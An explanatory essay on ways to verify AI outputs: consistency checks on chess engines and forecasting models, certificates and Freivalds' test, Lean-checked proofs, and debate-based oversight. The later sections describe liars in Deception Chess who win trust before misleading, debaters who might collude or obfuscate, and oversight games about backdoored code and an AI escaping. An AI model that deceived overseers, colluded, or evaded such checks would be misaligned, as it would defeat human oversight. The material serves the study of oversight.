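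When the researchers increased the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes (roughly, positions examined), violations of the recommended-move check became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the gap. They then looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest gaps, then combines and alters them. Among 50,000 positions, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of cases, and the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%. The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling because it was selecting for large ones. Like the attackers that beat KataGo, it only had to submit positions and read the results.

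### Is an inconsistent evaluation a bug?

Stockfish, the most widely used chess engine, also failed all four checks. An earlier group had reported similar failures. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced them under the original conditions, which limited the search to ten half-moves. Stockfish was much more consistent when they used deeper searches and positions from real games. After studying its source code, they concluded that the discrepancies were "not a bug, but a feature" of how engines explore moves. A program that cannot examine every possible continuation may explore a position and its mirror image differently, and so reach different estimates.

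That is a good reason not to have programmers look for a bug in the code. But at least one of the two evaluations a player reads at ten half-moves is still wrong. The practical question for a company is whether it runs its system with enough search to make such disagreements rare on its own cases.

Language models do far worse at evaluating chess. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees. No model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated positions as illegal, and in 818 answers they reported extra kings that were not on the board. Five of the six ran without extended reasoning, so newer models in their usual settings may do better.

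The study also shows how an average can hide failures. On rotated boards, GPT-5.1's average gap was about 25 pawns and Claude's was about 6. But those averages cover only the pairs in which the model gave both boards an ordinary score, which GPT-5.1 did in 366 pairs and Claude in only 48. Claude usually announced a forced checkmate or gave no evaluation for at least one of the boards. A buyer comparing two systems should therefore check how many pairs had unusable answers as well as the average gap.

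### From sports records to stock returns

The method suits forecasts because nobody can score them for accuracy until the event has happened. Testing a system on past events is a poor substitute, since its training data or web searches may contain the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem among others.

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should total 100%, but GPT-3.5-turbo missed that total by more than 20 points in 53% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 11%. Both models sometimes predicted that the world record for the 100 metres would get slower. They did worst on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(B) × P(A given B). GPT-4 strongly violated the rule in 59% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in 69%.

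The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the original and altered criminal records of 1,560 real defendants and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases (5%), its answer was no for the original record but yes for a worse one. These answers are inconsistent, which reveals an error even without knowing who deserved bail.

These models are now obsolete, and later work has improved the measurements. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten checks and measured each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, someone can bet against both at those odds and profit whichever wins. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on opposite events for more than half of the pairs. A failure meant a contradiction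 at least as bad as giving 50% to one side and 60% to the other.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, revisited the question with 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. They asked the models for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two adjoining ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. At those prices, someone could buy a $1 bet on each separate range for 78.33 cents in total and sell a $1 bet on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel, leaving a certain profit of 3.34 cents.

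The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked, against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but making a given model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

In further experiments, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent, and the worst remark increased the inconsistency about tenfold. Repeating each question and averaging the answers helped only a little, because the model usually repeated the same number. Asking all 14 questions in one request removed almost all the inconsistency. This result may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models scored very well on two simple checks that compared their probabilities for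 different outcomes of the same event.

Passing one consistency check does not reliably predict passing others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but it made errors in 29% of tests where its estimate should have only risen or only fallen as some quantity increased. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model on the outcomes of past events cut its consistency violations by 15% overall, but its violations on opposite events rose by 46%. A firm therefore needs to test the relations its own decisions depend on.

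### Four checks for a demand or credit model

Suppose a drinks distributor uses one model to forecast sales and another to decide which shops may buy on credit. Its staff could run checks like these before any sales or repayments come in. The figures are invented.

| Check | Related questions | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unit change | Next week's sales in bottles, then in cases of 12 | 1,200 bottles, but 130 cases, which is 1,560 bottles |
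| Monotonicity | A shop with one missed payment, then the same shop with three | The estimated chance of repayment rises from 88% to 91% |
| Totals | Average sales in the north, in the south, and in both regions together | 400 and 500 cases, but 1,050 together |
| Irrelevant detail | The same request with and without a remark about the sender's coffee | 1,200 bottles, then 1,320 |

The bottle forecasts differ by 360, so at least one is wrong by 180 or more. The sum of the three regional forecasts differs from the total by 150 cases, so at least one of them is wrong by 50 or more.

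The staff must first check that each relation holds. If a system forecasts averages, its forecasts for two regions should add up to its forecast for their total, but forecasts of medians need not. Judging whether monotonicity holds often requires knowledge of the business. A higher price usually reduces sales, but it might make a perfume more desirable. A forecast can also change what it predicts, as when the retailer used forecasts to decide shelf space, so two forecasts made under different shelf plans may disagree without either being wrong. Some systems also vary their answers at random, so the staff should ask the same question several times to see how much variation to expect.

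A monotonicity check would have caught the error in the hotel's pricing program. The program would have predicted more rooms sold at the higher of two prices for the same night, and a manager could have rejected that prediction without a trial. But the check would not have supplied the correct figure.

Because these tests don't require known outcomes, a firm can run thousands of them cheaply, and it may need that many to find rare failures. If a model fails as rarely as Leela did at the 0.5 level on rotated and reflected boards, 100 random tests have a 91% chance of finding nothing, and the firm would need about 3,300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Testers can save effort by concentrating on unusual products and customers, or by altering the cases with the largest gaps, as the genetic algorithm did.

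### Consistently wrong, and wrong in an unknown place

A demand model that halves every true figure would pass all four checks, because its bottles and cases would still agree and its regions would still add up, but the distributor would run out of stock everywhere. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of their checks, including the one on opposite events. A developer who trains a model to pass known checks may likewise get one that passes them without being accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

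A failed check does not show which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of forecasts that assign a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction and improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast worse, when it had been exactly right.

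They tested fixes on GPT-5.1 with web search, which still broke these rules. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, by only 2.8%. They got better results by training a second model to read the evidence and reasoning behind all the related forecasts and then revise them. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by 2.7%.

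An overseer can follow the same order by hand, using contradictions to decide which cases to examine first. When the north and south forecasts do not add up to the total forecast, the distributor's staff can compare their inputs, and may find that the regional forecasts counted a new supermarket contract twice. If the staff find no explanation, they still know that at least one forecast is wrong, and they can order a smaller quantity until sales figures arrive.

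## Answers that come with a cheap check: certificates, random tests and formal proofs

Consistency tests can expose a mistake, but answers that agree with one another can still all be wrong. For some questions, an overseer can confirm that an answer is right with far less work than it took to find. One example is whether 8,051 is a prime number. Someone working by hand might divide it by each prime in turn, and would not find a factor until 83, the 23rd prime. Anyone given the answer "no, because 83 × 97 = 8,051" can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra information that comes with an answer and lets a weaker party confirm it with little work.

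Whether a certificate exists depends on the exact claim. If the claim is that a planning program has found a delivery round shorter than 60 miles, the round itself is the certificate, and the dispatcher can check it by adding up eleven distances. If the claim is that no shorter round exists, adding up those distances doesn't help, because there are millions of other orders to rule out. Most computer scientists believe that no method can supply a short proof of this second claim for every set of addresses, though nobody has proved it.

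### A production plan with its proof attached

Some planning problems do have a short proof that an answer is the best possible. A workshop makes x tables and y stools a week. A table earns $30 and takes two hours on a machine and one hour of labour. A stool earns $20 and takes one hour of each. The workshop has 100 machine hours and 80 hours of labour, so its problem is to

maximise 30x + 20y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 and x + y ≤ 80, with x and y non-negative.

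Mathematicians call this a linear program, because the profit and the limits are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. A planning system proposes 20 tables and 60 stools, for a profit of $1,800. The manager can see that the plan fits, since it uses exactly 100 machine hours and 80 hours of labour. To show that no other plan earns more, the system supplies two multipliers, 10 for the machine limit and 10 for the labour limit. The manager multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

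20x + 10y ≤ 1,000

10x + 10y ≤ 800

30x + 20y ≤ 1,800

The left side of the last line is the profit. Every plan that stays within both limits also satisfies their sum, so no plan can earn more than $1,800.

A system cannot use bad multipliers to prove something false. Multipliers of 15 and 5 give 35x + 20y ≤ 1,900. Since x is not negative, the profit is no larger than the left side, so $1,900 is a valid but looser ceiling. Multipliers of 5 and 10 give 20x + 15y ≤ 1,300, which counts a table at $20 when it earns $30 and a stool at $15 when it earns $20. The manager can see that the left side falls short of the profit and reject $1,300 as a ceiling.

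The same check works at any size. If the profit is c·x and the limits are Ax ≤ b, then any non-negative multipliers u with Aᵀu ≥ c give c·x ≤ u·b for every permitted plan x. By strong duality, whenever a linear program has a best plan, some set of multipliers gives a ceiling exactly equal to that plan's profit, so a system that has found the best plan can always prove it. In this example, the multipliers also show that another machine hour would be worth $10. With 101 hours, the workshop could make 21 tables and 59 stools for a profit of $1,810.

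### Optimality gaps

Many business plans require whole numbers, which makes the proof harder. Suppose a lorry can carry 10 tonnes, and each crate weighs 3 tonnes and earns $300. If crates could be split, the lorry could carry three and a third of them and earn $1,000, so $1,000 is a ceiling on what any whole-crate plan can earn. The best plan found so far is three crates for $900. The optimality gap is the difference between the ceiling and the best plan, usually given as a share of the plan's value. Here it is 100/900, or about 11%.

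Three crates is already the best possible load, but the ceiling is still above $900. A solver, a program for problems of this kind, closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Three or fewer crates earn at most $900, and four or more weigh at least 12 tonnes, which is too heavy for the lorry. The ceiling therefore falls to $900 and the gap to zero.

Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX work like this on problems with many thousands of decisions, splitting cases to lower the ceiling while they search for better plans. By default, both stop when the gap between the best plan found and the ceiling is below 0.01%, but on a hard problem the user often runs out of time first. A manager might then have a plan worth $950,000 and a ceiling of $1 million. The plan may already be optimal, and at worst it falls $50,000 short of the best one, so the manager can judge whether another night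 of computing is worthwhile.

This is much better information than KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning, which stayed above 99% while it was losing a ring, because the ceiling follows from the limits by arithmetic. However, the solver still calculates and reports the gap itself. That calculation may involve millions of cases, each with its own multipliers, and solvers round their numbers as they go. Unless the solver writes out the cases for a separate program to check, the buyer is trusting the solver's code.

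### Freivalds' test

An overseer who can accept a small, known chance of error can sometimes check an answer that comes without a certificate. A matrix is a table of numbers, and companies often multiply matrices. For example, a company can multiply a table of the parts in each product by a table of the products in each order to find the parts each order needs. Multiplying two tables that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications by the ordinary method.

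In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a quicker way to check the result. Suppose a system claims that A × B = C. The checker draws a random list t of zeros and ones, one for each column of C. It multiplies B by t, multiplies A by that product, and checks whether the answer equals C times t. Each multiplication involves one table and a single list, so a round takes about 6 million operations, and ten rounds take about 3% of the work of the full multiplication.

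For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the system returns 21 in the last place. There are four possible lists:

| Random list t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Fails |
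| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Fails |

One round of the check misses this error half the time, and it never misses a wrong product more often than that, whatever the size of the tables. If an entry in some column of C is wrong, changing that column's digit in t from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in the entry's row, so the mismatch cannot be zero for both digits. A wrong product therefore passes ten rounds, each with a fresh list, with probability at most 1/1,024.

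That limit holds for every wrong product, including one designed to pass the check. KataGo's good average gave no such protection, because opponents could steer it into the rare cases where it played badly. Here the overseer draws the list after the system has committed to an answer, so the system can't tailor a wrong answer to the list. The guarantee would disappear if the system could predict the list. For example, if it could predict that the checker would draw (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column without being caught.

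The 1/1,024 is the chance that a wrong product passes, not the chance that a passing product is wrong. If 99% of a system's products were wrong, up to about 9% of those that passed ten rounds would still be wrong. Ten more rounds would cut that to about 1 in 10,000.

### What a sample can miss

Freivalds' test works so well because each round combines about half the entries in every row. Spot checks on single items are much weaker. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements, such as never giving a certain speaker two sessions at once, and it breaks one of them. An organiser who checks k different requirements at random finds the broken one with probability k/50, so a 95% chance takes 48 checks, almost the full list.

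Sampling works better when errors are common. If 10% of a large set of invoices are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen invoices are all correct is about 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 29. If only 1% are wrong, getting below 5% takes a sample of 299. A clean sample of 29 gives an accountant good reason to think that fewer than 10% of the invoices are wrong, but almost no reason to think that all of them are right. That may be enough for invoices, since the company can correct a few later. It isn't enough for a conference schedule, where one conflict leaves a room full of people without a speaker.

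If one of the million entries in a matrix product is wrong, recomputing 1,000 random entries finds the error 0.1% of the time, while a single round of Freivalds' test finds it half the time.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) doesn't assume, as the calculations above do, that whoever runs the check does it correctly. It models a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim and must accept or reject it within a limited number of rounds. Only a check with a known chance of catching a false claim counts as evidence. The person may also ask the model for an explanation, which may suggest where to look next but doesn't count toward acceptance, because a model can explain a false claim persuasively.

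Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person does it properly, and c the lowest chance that the person does it properly. In the worst case every bungled check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person rejects the claim after a single failure and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim they will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the actual risk stays below δ even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

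With Freivalds' test and perfect checking, the evidence doubles with each pass. It must reach 20 for a risk of 5%, which takes five passes. If the person does only 90% of checks properly, q̄ rises to 0.55. Five passes then give 19.9, just short of the target, so the person needs a sixth. The extra check makes accepting a false product less likely, but it also gives a correct product another chance to be rejected by mistake. With six checks, a correct product's chance of acceptance could be as low as 0.9⁶, or 53%.

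The same trade-off affects whether a task should be split into small checks. In a worked example using tables with 20 rows and 20 columns, Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' test with multiplying the tables in full. They aim to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones. The full multiplication would be exact if the person made no mistakes, but at the error rates they assume, it could accept 6.2% of false products. Five rounds meet both targets, accepting 3.3% of false products and 91.1% of true ones. Four rounds accept too many false products, and six reject too many true ones. The result depends heavily on how hard they assume each job to be. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they first assume, it also meets both targets.

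The schedule example is less encouraging. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements. If 90% of checks are done properly, an organiser who picks requirements at random, with repetition, needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a flawed schedule down to 5%. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes that many fallible checks is almost zero. Checking each requirement once is far better, provided the organiser works carefully.

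No one has yet tested the method with a human verifier. The paper's simulations used a second language model instead, and it neither ran the prescribed checks nor followed the acceptance rule. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet never changed were right 94% of the time, against 51% for the rest. On 513 harder questions from another test, the same pair did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Without a real check, a weak questioner may just be judging how good an answer sounds, a problem that also affects debate between systems.

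### What a proof assistant checks

Many claims concern infinitely many cases, so no sample of cases can settle them. Mathematicians confirm such claims by reading a proof, which is slow and fallible. In June 2026 an international group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one risk the declaration lists is that a proof can look convincing but contain an almost invisible error.

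With a proof assistant, a computer checks the proof instead of a human reader. Lean, the one that most AI developers use, is a programming language in which people or programs write out definitions, a claim and every step of its proof. A small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as a = 2k and b = 2m. Then a + b = 2(k + m), which is even by definition. If the author wrote 2(k − m) by mistake, Lean would report an error at that line.

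A reader can accept a formal proof from a system that is often wrong, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But Lean allows an author to leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or to add new axioms, and a proof that relies on either has not established its claim. The reader still has to check for both, which is quick because Lean can list what a proof depends on.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system descended from AlphaZero, used Lean to check its proofs. It trained on a huge number of formal problems and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, much as AlphaGo had learned from games it won. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, which brought DeepMind's total to the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem,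 while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

DeepMind had a language model translate its practice problems into Lean, but people translated the contest problems by hand. A mistranslated practice problem does little harm, since it is usually still a problem the system can practise on. If a contest problem had been mistranslated, the system would have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement.

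### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

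The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A tired referee can easily miss a wrong sign, which is the kind of mistake Lean rejects.

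Human checking has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

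Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Readers of a manuscript without a Lean proof need some idea of how often the model is wrong, which they can't get from a selection of its successes. The failure rate hardly matters once Lean has accepted a result, just as someone checking a factorization by multiplying 83 × 97 doesn't need to know how many wrong factors the other person tried.

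### What people have checked since

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an OpenAI model's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis, unlike other recent proofs by AI. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones. The model claimed that none of these other zeros has a real part beyond 7/8, and gave a separate proof for the easier boundary of 11/12. In late October the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the result, believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct but was still reviewing it with others, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*.

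Elsewhere, people have mostly checked the Lean code and what it states. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Its model took 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem probably holds, but a mathematician who builds on a step in the paper can't rely on Lean having checked it.

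In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof runs to 1,147 pages, with about a million lines of Lean. OpenAI appointed five outside physicists to examine it. They checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and said in November that they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. This division of labour is sensible, because the computer had already checked the steps. But the physicists also used Astra, OpenAI's own model, to help them digest the code, as HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* reports. The match between the code and the problem was the one thing Lean could not check,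 and the physicists relied partly on a system made by the company whose claim they were judging to check it.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematics library said they had full confidence in the proof. Both organisations have an interest in Lean's reputation, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

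That conclusion assumes that the Lean code states the right hypothesis. This is fairly safe here, because the statement is only a few lines long and many people can read it. The Yang–Mills committee had a harder task, since physicists must first agree on what it means for such a theory to exist.

### What a valid certificate leaves out

A company faces the same difficulty whenever it turns a business problem into formulas. The workshop's multipliers prove that no plan earns more than $1,800 given the profits and limits in the model. They would prove it just as well if the model were wrong:

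| What is true in the workshop | What happens to the plan of 20 tables and 60 stools | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs for 90 hours, not 100 | The workshop cannot finish it | 10 tables and 70 stools, $1,700 |
| A table earns $15, not $30 | It earns $1,500 | No tables and 80 stools, $1,600 |
| Customers will buy at most 50 stools | Ten stools stay unsold | 25 tables and 50 stools, $1,750 |

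The first two rows are wrong input figures and the last is a missing constraint. Rechecking the multipliers would not reveal any of them, but the manager can find some by putting old plans into the model. If the workshop made 30 tables and 50 stools last week and that plan breaks the model's constraints, at least one of the model's figures is wrong. If the workshop once made 60 stools and could not sell them all, but the model allows that plan, a constraint is missing. The sales staff could point this out without knowing what a linear program is.

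A formal statement may also not mean what its author intended. A firm might ask for a proof that its ordering software never lets the recorded stock of crates fall below zero. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction on them stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a programmer represents stock with these numbers, the proof is valid but trivial. The software can still accept an order for five crates when the warehouse holds three. As Zhang and colleagues point out, checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original claim. Someone has to read the statement and try it on cases like this one, where the right answer is obvious.

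That is possible for crates and machine hours because the firm knows what it wants to prove. A board deciding whether to buy another company has no such statement to prove. It could ask for a certificate that the price is the lowest the seller would accept, or that the purchase will pay off, but the first claim depends on what the seller is thinking and the second on future events.

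## Rival advisers: debate, critics and advice from stronger players

A board with no certificate to check must weigh arguments instead, often from people or systems that know more than it does. In 2023 a group of chess players acted out a small version of this problem in a game they called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a chess computer and took advice in an online chat from three stronger players. One adviser wanted the player to win, while the other two wanted the player to lose and tried to hide it. The organiser hoped to learn something about whether people could safely use advice from AI systems that might be lying.

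### Two games of Deception Chess

In the first game, the player was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers about 1,500 to 1,600. The organiser estimated the computer's rating at 1,200 to 1,300. With a 400-point deficit, the player's expected score without help would have been about 0.09, yet he won. This suggests that the advice was useful, although the computer also made several simple mistakes.

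The player won without working out whom to trust. At the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one adviser was honest, but that adviser was a liar. Both liars had suggested mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain his confidence. At move 21 the honest adviser mistakenly recommended a bad queen move, and the liar the player trusted talked the player out of it. Later the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice that he thought would win easily, but the others found it too suspicious.

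The player in the second game was new to chess and sometimes played the wrong move because he misread the notation. At move 22, one of the liars suggested taking a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted this was a horrible blunder, but time was running short and the player took the rook. The computer captured his queen and checkmated him on move 34. The player said afterwards that he was sure this adviser was lying, but he had not realised there were two liars. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to show why his move was better.

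With one win in two games, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The players, the computer's strength and the skill gap also changed between the games, and the organiser never arranged a third. The players also had some help that a company's board would lack when deciding on an acquisition. They could see how earlier advice had turned out before making their next move, whereas a company buys a given firm only once.

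Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, had proposed a similar game with machine advisers. They point out that a deceptive adviser can say anything an honest one can, so an honest adviser may need to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong to the player. They also show that advice can be worth following even when the adviser is probably dishonest. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and the adviser knows which one but has only a 20% chance of being honest. Following the advice wins 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

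### Why a lie might be harder to defend

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and a judge can ask questions. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

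An accounting dispute shows why this might be true. Suppose a system gives a false total for 1,024 invoices, and the manager has no time to add them up. A rival system prompts it for the totals of the first 512 and the last 512. If the two figures do not add up to the original total, the manager sees the contradiction. If they do, at least one of them is false, and the rival identifies it and has that half split again. After ten splits, the two systems give different figures for a single invoice, which the manager can look up. If only one invoice were wrong, checking one at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit.

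A lying adviser has to defend any part of its story that the rival attacks, and the rival needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who can't tell which of two recommended moves is better can let two strong programs play the game out and then count the score.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The judge must be able to settle the last point in dispute and willing to give up a false belief. The debaters must be about equally skilled, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other cannot refute. They must also compete, since two systems that cooperate could agree on a lie. Finally, there must be evidence that neither side can fake, or the dispute may never be settled.

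Irving and colleagues call their claim an empirical matter, and tested it only on a simple task. A program that saw six random bright pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels instead, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program chose the right digit 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance and could benefit from any mistake. In both versions, the debaters had no way to lie about a pixel.

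Verbal arguments are easier to misuse. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. A liar can also build an argument so tangled that even an equally able rival cannot find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, note that debate assumes one of the two systems is truthful, which an overseer may not know. Their alternative doesn't need that assumption, but it works only for computations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the information they use were wrong.

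### Weak judges with one adviser or two

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared consultancy and debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and the debaters, and most of the judges were weaker language models. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. They also did better with debate than without help if the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

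A real adviser would usually recommend the answer it believed. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at those cases, judges did slightly better under consultancy than under debate if the adviser was right, but much worse if it was wrong. The choice between the two therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge behaves like this:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
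|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right recommendation | 95% | 88% |
| Rejects a wrong recommendation | 20% | 50% |

If the adviser is right 84% of the time, the judge makes the right decision in 83% of cases under consultancy and 82% under debate. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the judge is right in 65% of cases under consultancy and 73% under debate. Debate leads to more correct decisions whenever the adviser is right less than about 81% of the time. A firm may prefer debate even with a better adviser if wrong approvals are expensive. With the 84% adviser, the judge approves 8 bad recommendations in every 100 cases under debate and 13 under consultancy, but rejects about six more good ones under debate.

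The models in this study are now old, and nobody had trained them to debate. Human judges might also have reacted differently.

### When the gap is 400 points

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and a stronger system grows. They had language models of varying ability play four games in which one side oversaw and the other tried to get past it. They fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general Elo rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and used those lines to calculate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher.

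| Game | What the overseer has to do | Modelled success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The 51.7% in Debate shows almost no benefit from the judge's skill at that gap, because a judge who tosses a coin between two answers is right 50% of the time. The score looks far better than those in the other games, where a player who acts at random almost never wins.

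The estimates already assume the most favourable number of oversight steps. A trusted model may oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90% of the time works 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues also assume that their trend lines continue beyond the models they tested. Their main debate test gave a more hopeful result. More capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters, so a firm may gain more from improving the judge than it loses when the debaters improve.

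### Debates before human judges

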